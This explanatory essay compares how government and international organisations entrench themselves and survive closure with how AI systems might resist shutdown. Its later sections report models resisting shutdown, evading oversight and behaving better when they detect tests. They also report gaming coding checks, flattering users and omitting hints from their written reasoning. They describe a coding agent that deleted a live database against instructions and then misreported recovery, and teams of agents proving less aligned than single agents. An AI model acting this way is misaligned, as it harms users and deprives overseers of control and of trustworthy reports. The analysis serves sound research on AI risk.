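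Users can leave more easily if they can take their data with them. American mobile phone companies have had to let customers keep their numbers since 2003. Minjung Park estimated in 2011 that this cut prices by about 1% on the plans with the fewest minutes and nearly 7% on those with the most. Customers who didn't switch therefore gained too, since companies had to compete to keep them. But making switching easier doesn't always lead many people to switch. Britain's banks began moving customers' regular payments for them within seven working days in 2013, but three years later the competition regulator found that only about 3% of personal customers changed bank in a year.

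A sponsor can do something similar by owning an agency's records from the start and requiring staff to keep them in a form others can use. This would have cost Parliament much less in the inspectorate's first year than after forty years of surveys.

### When dependence reflects a useful service

People also depend on organisations that are good at something difficult. The US National Weather Service gives away its observations and forecasts, and the private forecasters that build products on them would be in serious trouble if it closed. They depend on it because satellites, radar and weather balloons are expensive, not because its staff have hidden data to keep competitors out.

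A sponsor would stay with a useful organisation even if switching cost nothing, because no replacement would be better, but it stays with an entrenched one because switching costs too much. The two look alike from outside because sponsors stay with both. A sponsor can learn more by asking for things that would make leaving easier, such as a copy of the records, a shorter contract or training for outsiders. A useful organisation may have reasons to refuse some of these, such as protecting people's privacy, but its staff should have less to fear from the request.

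Many organisations are both useful and entrenched. The maintenance workers Crozier studied could mend the machines, and the factories would have stopped without them. But they had also hidden the plans that would have let others learn to do the repairs.

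## How often organisations die, and what that says about the theory

If a sponsor loses so much by leaving an organisation, few organisations should ever close. Downs believed this of bureaus, and many political scientists repeated it, although hardly anyone had counted how many closed. The American political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first serious attempt in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which listed the organisations inside the US government's executive departments in 1923 and again in 1973. Of the 175 on the first list, only 27 (15%) had died by 1973. In an average year, about 28 of every 10,000 government organisations died, while about 57 of every 10,000 businesses failed. The real gap was probably wider, because the usual index of business failures left out businesses that closed without leaving debts.

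Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found a much higher death rate than Kaufman. Of the 426 federal agencies he followed, all created between 1946 and 1997, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, also gives 59%, but Lewis's own article gives 62%. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life, which works out at about 3.8 deaths a year for every 100 agencies, compared with about 0.3 for Kaufman's 15% over 50 years.

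### Why the counts differ

Much of the difference comes from sampling. The Civilian Conservation Corps, for example, opened in 1933 and closed in 1942, so it appears on neither of Kaufman's lists. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 federal bodies that date from President Roosevelt's first term. According to their dates, 43 were gone by 1965, and a comparison of 1923 with 1973 would miss all 43. Kaufman's 1923 list also contained many old bodies with core government functions, and he admitted that it was heavily biased towards continuity.

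Kaufman and Lewis also disagreed about what counts as a death. For Kaufman, an organisation died only when the boundary around its group of people disappeared. Lewis ignored simple changes of name and agencies that moved whole into a larger one, but he counted a death if an agency's name, location and functions all changed, even if many of the staff stayed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. When the National Archives moved into another agency in 1949, Lewis counted it as a new agency because it had a new name and extra duties, but Boin and colleagues counted it as the old one because it had the same head, building and staff.

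The number of organisational deaths depends heavily on whether it includes organisations replaced by a successor. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood studied 2,245 organisational changes in the federal government between 1933 and 1982. Glor (2013) reports in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* that 14% were outright terminations, while in 49% a successor took over. Counting both as deaths gives four and a half times as many as counting only terminations.

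The right definition of an organisation's death depends on which theory is being tested. If officials mainly want to keep their jobs, they succeed when a successor agency hires them all, as happened for most of the remaining staff of the Civil Aeronautics Board. If they identify with a particular institution, losing it is a defeat even when they keep their jobs. Lewis's figures are therefore good evidence that sponsors can break up an agency, but weaker evidence that they can get rid of its people or its work.

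Politics explains some of the deaths. Lewis found that the risk of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to die as those created by executive action. But agencies also die when a friendly party is in power. Of the New Deal bodies that died, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress, and about half of all 63 lasted no more than 12 years. O'Leary (2015) found that a change of party was not a significant factor in the cull of public bodies that Britain's coalition government announced in 2010. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be on the list for abolition or merger.

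Downs had also claimed that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this with Lewis's data and found that the risk of termination rises at first and peaks about five years after an agency starts. They argue that this is because politicians need time to learn whether a new agency is any good, and learn mostly from rare and conspicuous failures. They also found fewer terminations when the government's deficit was high. Severance pay and replacement bodies have to be paid for immediately, while any savings from closing an agency come later.

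### International organisations

Bernholz asked whether international organisations were unable to die, and used the Bank for International Settlements to explain why they might be. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, points out that we can't learn what keeps organisations alive by studying only the survivors, since the dead ones may have had the same features. She listed 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist.

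That share isn't directly comparable with Lewis's 59%, because some of her organisations had nearly two centuries in which to die and others had ten years. She also left out bodies that other international organisations had set up, and an earlier study of the 1980s and early 1990s found that such bodies died faster.

Many of the deaths coincided with wars and the end of empires. Security organisations died more often than average and usually had no replacement. Technical and scientific bodies died less often, and states often replaced them with new ones that did similar work. Organisations with worldwide membership or several broadly defined functions lasted longer, probably because they could shift to other work when one function was no longer needed. This supports Bernholz's view that broad founding tasks help an organisation survive, though it also suggests that the BIS is a favourable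 case rather than a typical one. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that states dissolve major organisations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, but still identifies 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

Some of the survivors do very little. The political scientist Julia Gray examined international economic organisations in 2018 and judged that only about 52% were functioning properly. Roughly 10% were dead, and the other 38% were what she called zombies, which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. The zombies tended to be unable to attract good staff or act independently of their members. Counting only deaths would make them look like successes. They are the most interesting group for the theory of self-preservation, although a zombie may survive without any effort by its staff, because its members can't be bothered to close it.

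### The closure of USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had many of the usual protections against closure. President Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961, and a 1998 law established it as an independent agency. Congress had also required the government to consult lawmakers before reorganising it. USAID managed about $40 billion a year, some of which went to American farmers, charities, universities and contractors.

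On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. Within weeks the administration had stopped most payments, closed USAID's headquarters and put most of its staff on leave. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, became the agency's acting head. On 10 March he announced that, after a six-week review, the administration had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes, or about 5,200 contracts. The State Department took over most of the remaining thousand or so on 1 July. Most of USAID's roughly 10,000 staff lost their jobs.

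The legal protections failed largely because they worked slowly. A charity that isn't being paid has to lay people off within weeks, but a lawsuit takes months, and by the time a judge rules there may be little left to restore. The people who depended on USAID most lived in other countries and couldn't vote in American elections, and the agency's allies cared more about their own part of its work than about the agency itself. In February 2025 several Republicans from farming states introduced a bill to move Food for Peace, which buys American crops for hungry people abroad, to the Department of Agriculture. The bill would have protected the crop purchases but not USAID.

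Lewis's findings would have marked USAID as vulnerable, since it began under a Democratic president and Congress and ended when Republicans controlled both. But Republicans had also controlled both for most of George W. Bush's presidency, and he greatly increased foreign aid.

The courts have mostly ruled on who may sue over the dismantling of USAID, and where. In March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang, in Maryland, found that the dismantling probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. In July another judge dismissed a case brought by staff unions because he thought federal employment boards should hear such complaints first. Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid that month at the president's request, but it did not repeal the 1998 law that established USAID as an agency, so USAID still existed in law at the end of 2025. By then, no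 court had finally decided whether a president could close it without Congress.

So a determined president can close a large agency quickly, at least if Congress doesn't object. It's much less clear that the agency's performance had anything to do with the closure. Reviewing about 6,200 contracts in six weeks means reviewing almost 150 a day, including weekends, which leaves little time to find out which of them worked. Whether an organisation survives or dies is therefore poor evidence of how useful it was.

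### Selection without intent

The idea set out at the beginning is that sponsors close candid organisations more often, which leaves the guarded ones behind. This process can only have a large effect if many organisations close, and at Lewis's rate many do.

Suppose that 10 of 100 organisations are self-preserving, meaning that their habits make them hard to close. Suppose also that these organisations die at a rate of 1% a year and the other 90 at 4%. After 50 years, about 6.1 of the first group and 11.7 of the second remain, so self-preserving organisations are 34% of the survivors. After 100 years, about 3.7 and 1.5 remain, and the self-preserving share is 71%.

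The overall death rate in this example falls from 3.7% a year at the start to 3.0% after 50 years and 1.9% after 100, even though each organisation's risk stays the same. An observer would wrongly conclude that organisations become more durable with age. The falling risk that Carpenter and Lewis found after the fifth year therefore does not by itself show that agencies learn to protect themselves.

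New organisations weaken the effect. If a new organisation replaces each one that dies, and 10% of the new ones are self-preserving, the self-preserving share reaches only 20% after 50 years and 25% after 100, and it never passes 31%.

Selection also has little effect if organisations change their habits often. Suppose there are no new entrants, but each year 9% of the self-preserving organisations reform, perhaps under a new director, and 1% of the others become self-preserving. If both groups died at the same rate, these changes would hold the self-preserving share at 10%. If 1% of the self-preserving organisations and 4% of the others died each year, the share would rise to only about 13%. Selection is therefore most likely to matter for features that are hard to change, such as an agency's legal structure.

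There is some evidence for this kind of selection. Congress often designs agencies to limit the president's control over them. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) warned that if these agencies also last longest, presidents will find it increasingly hard to manage the government. His research suggested that they do last longer. But among the New Deal bodies, Boin and colleagues found that independence or a governing board increased the risk of closure for roughly the first six years and reduced it afterwards.

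Evidence about candour is much thinner. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians judge agencies mainly by conspicuous failures. If so, an agency that hides its failures should live longer, but Carpenter and Lewis did not measure concealment. A few agencies seem to have suffered for what they reported. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and it annoyed Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. The Eisenhower administration abolished it in 1953. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, though many Republicans objected mainly that it had strayed into subjects such as health care. Two cases are too few to establish a death rate for candid agencies. To do that, researchers would need to score a few hundred agencies for candour early in their lives and then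 follow them.

### Tests of Michels's law

Michels predicted that large organisations would develop entrenched leaders, who would then have an interest in keeping the organisation going. The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman interviewed about 500 of its members in New York for their study of the union, *Union Democracy* (1956). Two parties had competed for the union's offices for decades, and members regularly voted incumbents out.

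Michels argued that leaders cling to office partly because they can't face returning to their old lives. Printers were well paid, so a defeated official could go back to the print shop without losing much income or status. Printers also worked odd hours and socialised with one another, and their many clubs gave them ways to organise that the leadership did not control. The absence of oligarchy in the printers' union contradicts Michels's law but supports his reasoning, because the causes he proposed were weak there. But Lipset and his colleagues chose the union because it was unusual, and they doubted many others could copy it. In 1986, after new technology had destroyed much of the trade, its members voted to merge into a larger union.

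In 2014 Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill published a much larger test, a study of 683 volunteer-run wikis (websites that their readers can edit) hosted by the company Wikia. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. The existing administrators did more of the work on the pages where contributors discuss policy, and they undid more edits by experienced contributors who were not administrators. This happened even though wikis ought to resist oligarchy, since anyone can join and discontented contributors can copy the material and start again elsewhere.

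Growing sites may attract more bad edits, so some of the reversals could be sensible quality control, though that is a weaker explanation for reversing the work of experienced editors. The administrators had no salaries to protect, so a wish to keep a job can't explain the pattern, but attachment to the project or to their standing in it might.

The two studies suggest that Michels described a common tendency which particular conditions can prevent. They provide less evidence about self-preservation, because neither measured whether leaders sacrificed the organisation's purpose to its survival. A small group might, for example, run a wiki for ten years and improve it.

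### Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* ends an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to make an agency's supporters win a vote to keep it, when normally its opponents would have to win one to close it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and roughly 35 other states followed within about five years. Several later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies.

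Texas has kept its review system. A commission made up mostly of legislators, with its own staff, reviews agencies about every 12 years. It counts more than 90 abolished since 1977, but over half had at least some of their work transferred to another agency. Agencies are usually renewed with changes. The reviews may still be worthwhile, because they force officials to answer questions they could otherwise put off.

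The evidence from Washington is mixed on whether a planned end shortens an agency's life. The 11 of 63 New Deal bodies that had a sunset clause lasted 21.6 years on average, against 29.8 for the rest, but Boin and colleagues found no significant effect after allowing for other differences. With only 11 cases, they could easily have missed a moderate one. They also suggest that a closing date may protect an agency for a time, since critics see no reason to attack something due to disappear. In Lewis's data, by contrast, agencies designed to be temporary were more than three times as likely to end in any given year. Many of these had a job that could be finished, like the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold off the assets of failed savings banks. A closing date may have little effect by itself if the job has no natural end. Governments kept renewing the UN refugee agency's original three-year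 term, for example, until they removed the time limit in 2003.

Sunset clauses can also strengthen a useful agency's bargaining position. In the earlier budget example, parliament could refuse a poor offer because last year's programme of bridge surveys would continue. But if the inspectorate is due to expire, refusal leaves parliament with no surveys, and the director can return to her original ultimatum. To avoid this, parliament needs to write the renewal terms itself, using its own figures.

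Politicians can exploit the same deadline for other purposes. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses doctors. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, had held up the renewal to force a special session on unrelated bills, including one about which toilets transgender people could use. Nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, and legislators renewed the board that summer.

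The Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, is one of the New Deal survivors. Its authority to make new loans lapsed in July 2015, after conservatives in Congress had campaigned against it as a subsidy for large companies. In October the House voted 313 to 118 to revive it, and it was lending again by the end of the year. But its opponents kept the Senate from confirming enough directors for a quorum until May 2019, and without one the bank couldn't approve deals worth more than $10 million.

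## Where AI systems fail in similar ways, and where the comparison breaks down

Officials who fight closure usually have a salary, a reputation or a belief to protect. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to resist shutdown too, even though such systems earn nothing and may not value survival for its own sake. These researchers cite *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share sub-goals such as continued existence and more resources.

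### From a goal to a reason to survive

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which uses the word "drive" for a tendency that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract it. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) applies the idea to a robot built only to play chess. The robot chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it will try to stay on, even if nobody has given it a fear of death. It will also try to get more computers and energy.

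This only works if the robot chooses consistently, and Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to do so. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting fuel. A system that could rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, until it behaved like the rational agent in economics textbooks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the best-known statement of the thesis, avoided the word "drive" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

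His argument begins with an agent whose goal is some way in the future. An organisation's purpose comes from its sponsor, and the people who do the work also have their own aims.

An AI agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it is still running, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Some members of organisations reason in the same way. Michels's socialists, for example, thought the revolution depended on the party. But staff can also lose their pay when an organisation closes, whether or not its purpose suffers.

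An AI agent must recognise a reason to preserve itself, and plan accordingly, before that reason can affect what it does. Bostrom thought more intelligent agents were more likely to do this. Organisations can protect themselves without such planning. A clerk who softens a report to avoid an awkward meeting isn't thinking about the organisation's survival, and selection can favour guarded agencies without anyone intending it.

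Finally, the agent needs a way to prevent its shutdown that damages its goals less than the shutdown would. The director of the bridge inspectorate has one, because she controls what parliament knows.

Suppose parliament gives an AI agent the single goal of getting every bridge surveyed by December. The agent has a 90% chance of succeeding if it keeps running. Replacing it with a better system that has the same goal would raise the chance to 95%, while cancelling the surveys would reduce it to zero. The agent then has a reason to resist cancellation but not replacement, whereas a human director who will lose her job either way has a reason to resist both.

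An agent like this never displaces its goal in Merton's sense, because survival remains only a means. The danger is that its goal may differ from what the sponsor meant, and that it has a reason to protect that goal as well as its own survival. Bostrom thought that keeping the same final goals could matter even more to software than survival, since a program can copy itself to another machine. Such an agent might accept deletion if a copy carried on, but object to retraining that would change its goals.

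### How much the thesis predicts

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that many versions of the argument don't justify the step from what would be useful to an agent to what it will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many AI agents would seek power even if this meant permanently disempowering humanity. In his view, neither the usual informal arguments nor a leading mathematical theorem shows this.

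He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This suggests it could recognise a badly specified goal, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of conduct. The same was true when senior American officials were surveyed about how much they wanted the government to spend.

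*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. Tarsney represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by assigning values to the possible outcomes at random, then asks what an agent with those goals would choose. If one option leaves outcomes A, B and C open and another leaves only A, the agent does better with the first option whenever B or C is its favourite, which is two-thirds of the time. When A is its favourite, it loses nothing by choosing the first option.

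But if one option leads to A or B and the other to C or D, an agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer either. Tarsney proves that many choices are like this, so we can't rank the options by power without knowing something about what the agent wants. He expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used similar methods and found that agents with random desires would tend slightly to preserve those desires and leave less to chance. That partly supports Bostrom, though the tendency is much weaker than a drive.

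*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments in which models from several companies resisted shutdown, and tests in which a model tried to evade human oversight. Researchers designed these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so we can't infer from the results how common it would be in ordinary use.

The tests also don't show that the models were planning to survive. Researchers at Palisade Research, which ran some of the tests, suggested that rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and coding may also teach them to work around obstacles. If so, the cause is closer to a badly designed bonus scheme than to the chess robot's reasoning.

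AI systems could also become hard to switch off through selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems vary, that companies copy the successful ones, and that firms which loosen the limits on their systems may outcompete those that don't. Systems that are hard to remove would then spread even if their designers never wanted that. Hendrycks relies heavily on hypothetical stories and general evolutionary theory. Developers also have more control over selection than legislatures do, because they can test a model before release and discard it if it is hard to control. But customers also influence which models survive, and they may prefer the ones that are hardest to give up.

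### Four mechanisms compared

| In organisations | In AI systems | Is the cause alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff soften bad news on its way up | Models flatter users or overstate their own success | Largely: both can earn rewards by pleasing someone who can't check |
| Leaders publish good findings and withhold bad ones | Models behave better when they seem to be in a test | Unclear: the outcome is alike, but nobody may be hiding anything |
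| Officials acquire new tasks and powers | Agents do things outside their task | Mostly only the outcome |
| Sponsors and users can't afford to leave | People and firms come to rely on a deployed system | Largely: alternatives decay while people don't use them |

The closest match to filtering is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People in the study also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the models more.

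Developers train models on people's ratings, so a model can learn to flatter for much the same reason that Prendergast's employee learns to agree with her boss. Like the boss, the person giving the rating often can't check the answer. But the model has no promotion to lose, and unlike the employee, it may not be holding back a more honest answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company attributed the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the formal tests and user trials looked good. The testers' unease was lost more easily than the numbers as information passed up the company, as one would expect in a human hierarchy.

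Models can overstate their success as well. In another 2025 study, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks whose automatic checks contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the time. A manager who saw only the pass rate would have mistaken the cheating for good work.

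An AI counterpart to selective disclosure is harder to find. Chin reports that in one Anthropic study, Claude was much more likely to misbehave when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real rather than a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its testers will see it misbehave in 2.8% of them (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%) and will think it is more than three times as safe as it is.

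Volkswagen deliberately created a similar gap by fitting diesel cars with software that cut their emissions during official tests. A model could show such a gap because it deliberately behaves well for testers, or because its training mostly covered situations that looked like tests and its good behaviour didn't carry over to others. The Anthropic result doesn't show which explanation is right, and the scenarios that Claude treated as real may have differed from the rest in other ways. Either way, good test results are less reassuring than they look, but testers can't assume that a model with good results is hiding bad behaviour.

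When an agent exceeds its task, the resemblance to a growing bureau is mostly superficial. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, incorrectly, that he couldn't recover the data. The agent gained no budget or lasting authority from this. Replit responded by separating customers' live databases from the ones its agent works on.

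The bureaus Downs described gained territory over years, usually with a sponsor's consent. The nearest AI equivalent is the gradual delegation that Hendrycks describes, in which a company stops checking a system's work after months without a mistake, gives it vaguer instructions, and eventually lets it control bank accounts and other AI systems. People cause this expansion, much as governments did when they asked the UN's refugee agency to take on more. Bostrom expected many agents to want more resources, but he acknowledged that an agent might not pursue them if they were hard to acquire or if it faced competitors of similar strength. Such an agent would resemble the agencies that turned down new work.

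Reliance on AI systems can grow in the same way as reliance on organisations. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found potentially precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose some of their skill, the centres were in a similar position to the councils that let their own surveyors go, because switching off the AI would leave them finding fewer growths than if they had never bought it.

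### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many ChatGPT users became attached to the model's warm style. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the option to choose older models. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* describes some users grieving for what they considered a friend and confidant, and others complaining that GPT-5's answers were brief and dry.

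According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI gave way within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Sam Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much some of the old model's qualities mattered to people. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 X posts from the week the model disappeared. She found that over 33% described it as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, Free Press Journal reports. People who post about losing a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, so these figures describe the protest rather than ChatGPT's customers in general.

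On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and liked its conversational style. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the dependence look smaller than it was, because most users were on the free service and couldn't choose GPT-4o, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is still several hundred thousand people.

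Some users relied on the model for practical help. PhilStar Tech (2026) quotes a woman recovering from a chronic illness who used it to manage her energy and prepare questions for medical appointments. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

This time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal. It had given two weeks' notice instead of none, and it argued that improvements in its newer models had made the change easier. Keeping GPT-4o had also become riskier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that critics had described a version of the model as borderline sycophantic, and according to Small, the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model. We can't tell how much each of these factors mattered, but several of them made withdrawing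 the model more attractive relative to keeping it.

Software developers kept access for longer. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said the model would remain available through the API, the service that lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. That access is also ending in stages. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reports that OpenAI switched off o1 and old versions of GPT-4 in the API on 23 October 2026, so programs that relied on them had to change model. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for GPT-4o itself, and warns website owners that their plug-ins may depend on GPT-4o's smaller version.

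The campaign was still going in October, eight months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while keeping its training data and methods private. People could then run the model without OpenAI, but the company could no longer withdraw it, even if someone found a serious fault.

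There is no sign that GPT-4o organised any of this. The Tennessee Valley Authority's leaders chose their allies, whereas GPT-4o acquired supporters because its training had made it pleasant to talk to and people had built habits and work around it. OpenAI was less innocent, since a company that sells subscriptions benefits when customers get attached. But the attachment then made it harder for OpenAI to move everyone to a newer model, as it wanted to do.

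### Shutdown without resistance

OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 supports one argument for comparing AI systems with institutions. If a system becomes central enough to people's work, those in charge may decide that turning it off would be too disruptive, even if they doubt its safety and the system doesn't resist. The Post Office kept using Horizon, and governments have rescued large banks, for similar reasons. Hendrycks adds that a capable AI system might make itself essential on purpose, for example by getting involved in power grids, finance or users' personal lives.

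A sponsor can deal with accidental dependence by keeping an alternative ready, as parliament might do with a second surveying body. An alternative may not be enough if the system is working to undermine it. The historical cases of entrenchment are good evidence for accidental dependence, because the difficulty of replacing an organisation doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems would deliberately make sponsors dependent on them.

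Critics of the analogy point out that institutions are made of people, who may leak documents, refuse orders or resign. A large conspiracy needs many people to keep quiet, and their interests often conflict. This protection is unreliable, as the Challenger launch and the infected blood scandal showed, although someone usually did object, and their memos later helped investigators. An AI system has no human colleagues who might object unless people remain involved in its work. Experiments are needed to find out how far teams of AI agents would check one another.

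Institutions also act slowly. A bureau that wants a bigger mandate has to hire people, win a budget and persuade a legislature, which gives opponents time to organise. Software can act in seconds and on many computers at once. But slowness can also hurt the sponsor. A government that needs a year to pass a law may be unable to keep up with a fast-moving system, and USAID's defenders lost partly because the courts were slower than the administration.

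The critics' most important point is that institutions tend to be weak when they oppose an interest that their members and the public share. Institutions depend on those people for money, labour and obedience, so even a powerful agency would struggle to do something that nearly everyone regarded as a disaster. Most of the damage in the earlier cases happened where the victims were few or had little power, as with haemophilia patients and postmasters, or where people disagreed about what they wanted. An AI system that depended less on human cooperation would be less constrained in this way, though for now AI systems still need people to supply their chips and electricity.

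Institutions may also be better behaved than the analogy suggests. The US Federal Reserve has great power over the economy and broad goals (stable prices and maximum employment), which it pursues mostly within the law. Many safety researchers would consider an AI system with the same powers and equal restraint a major success. Today's chatbots are not a fair comparison, because they have far less power to misuse.

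If institutions are usually restrained, their record is poor evidence that AI systems will seize power. But if they are restrained because their staff can refuse to comply and the public can withdraw its cooperation, that record offers no reassurance about AI systems that need neither staff nor public cooperation.

### Copying, inspection and retraining

A sponsor can control an AI system in some ways that it could never control a bureau. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) suggest how people might keep an institution staffed by advanced AI faithful to its goals. Developers might design AI workers without the other desires, such as for status or survival, that human workers nearly always have. They could also test the AI workers in thousands of simulated emergencies before trusting them with a real one.

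Copying would also help correct drift. If long experience had changed an AI official's judgement, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original and ask what it would have done. It could also put a hard decision to several copies with slightly different experiences and take a majority vote. If each copy is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right about 94% of the time. But if every copy has the same blind spot, five will be no better than one, as with NASA's formally separate channels. Copies of a single model are more likely to share a blind spot than engineers who trained at different universities.

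Finnveden and colleagues also see a danger in such faithfulness. Institutions have often changed course because their leaders died, their members rebelled or new generations wanted something different. AI staff might never age, and people could store the AIs' goals without error. They argue that such an institution, if dominant enough to defend itself, could pursue the same goals for millions of years. If those goals were bad, self-preservation would be a much bigger problem, because the sponsor could not count on a new director to change course.

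Developers can record everything a model writes and examine the numbers inside it, which no parliament can do with a director's mind. But Thorstad notes that even current systems are hard to interpret. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Like an official's memo, this reasoning is useful evidence of how a decision was made, but it can leave out what influenced the model. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that contained hints to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

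According to Chin, Anthropic retrained Claude on examples of its safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI, which cut the rate of one kind of misconduct in a test from 65% to 19%. More recent models scored at or near zero. The company later found four other kinds of misbehaviour in tests of models working independently. Chin concludes that the same motive had reappeared in another form, but several unrelated faults would explain the results equally well. NASA had a similar difficulty, though it took 17 years to emerge. The agency reformed itself after losing Challenger, then lost Columbia to a different technical problem.

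Developers can also undo a change to a model completely. When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version within days. No government can return an agency's staff to their earlier habits that way. OpenAI acted quickly because users noticed the flattery at once and mocked it. A milder version that people enjoyed might have stayed in use for years.

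## What happens when AI agents are organised into teams

Companies increasingly give large jobs to several AI agents at once, with one agent dividing up the work and others doing the parts. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such a team an *AI organisation*, meaning that its agents have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards one goal. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, they found that teams of Claude agents often behaved worse than a single agent running on the same model, although a team should be at least as careful as a single agent if its members check one another well.

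### The experiment

Ten of the twelve tasks took place in a simulated consultancy, and each was based on a case that a US federal agency had pursued. In one, a bank wants more profit from consumer loans. According to its data, the most profitable borrowers are often poorer households and minority communities who keep refinancing. AI agents playing managers, specialists and interns discussed the request by email, and a "communications director" wrote the proposal. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and acted out the discussion alone.

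AI graders then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave.

In the other two tasks, agents wrote one program that ranked news articles and another that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals conflicted because false articles attracted more readers and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divided the work among coders, who approved each other's code. The researchers scored the finished programs on new data, so these results did not depend on a grader's opinion.

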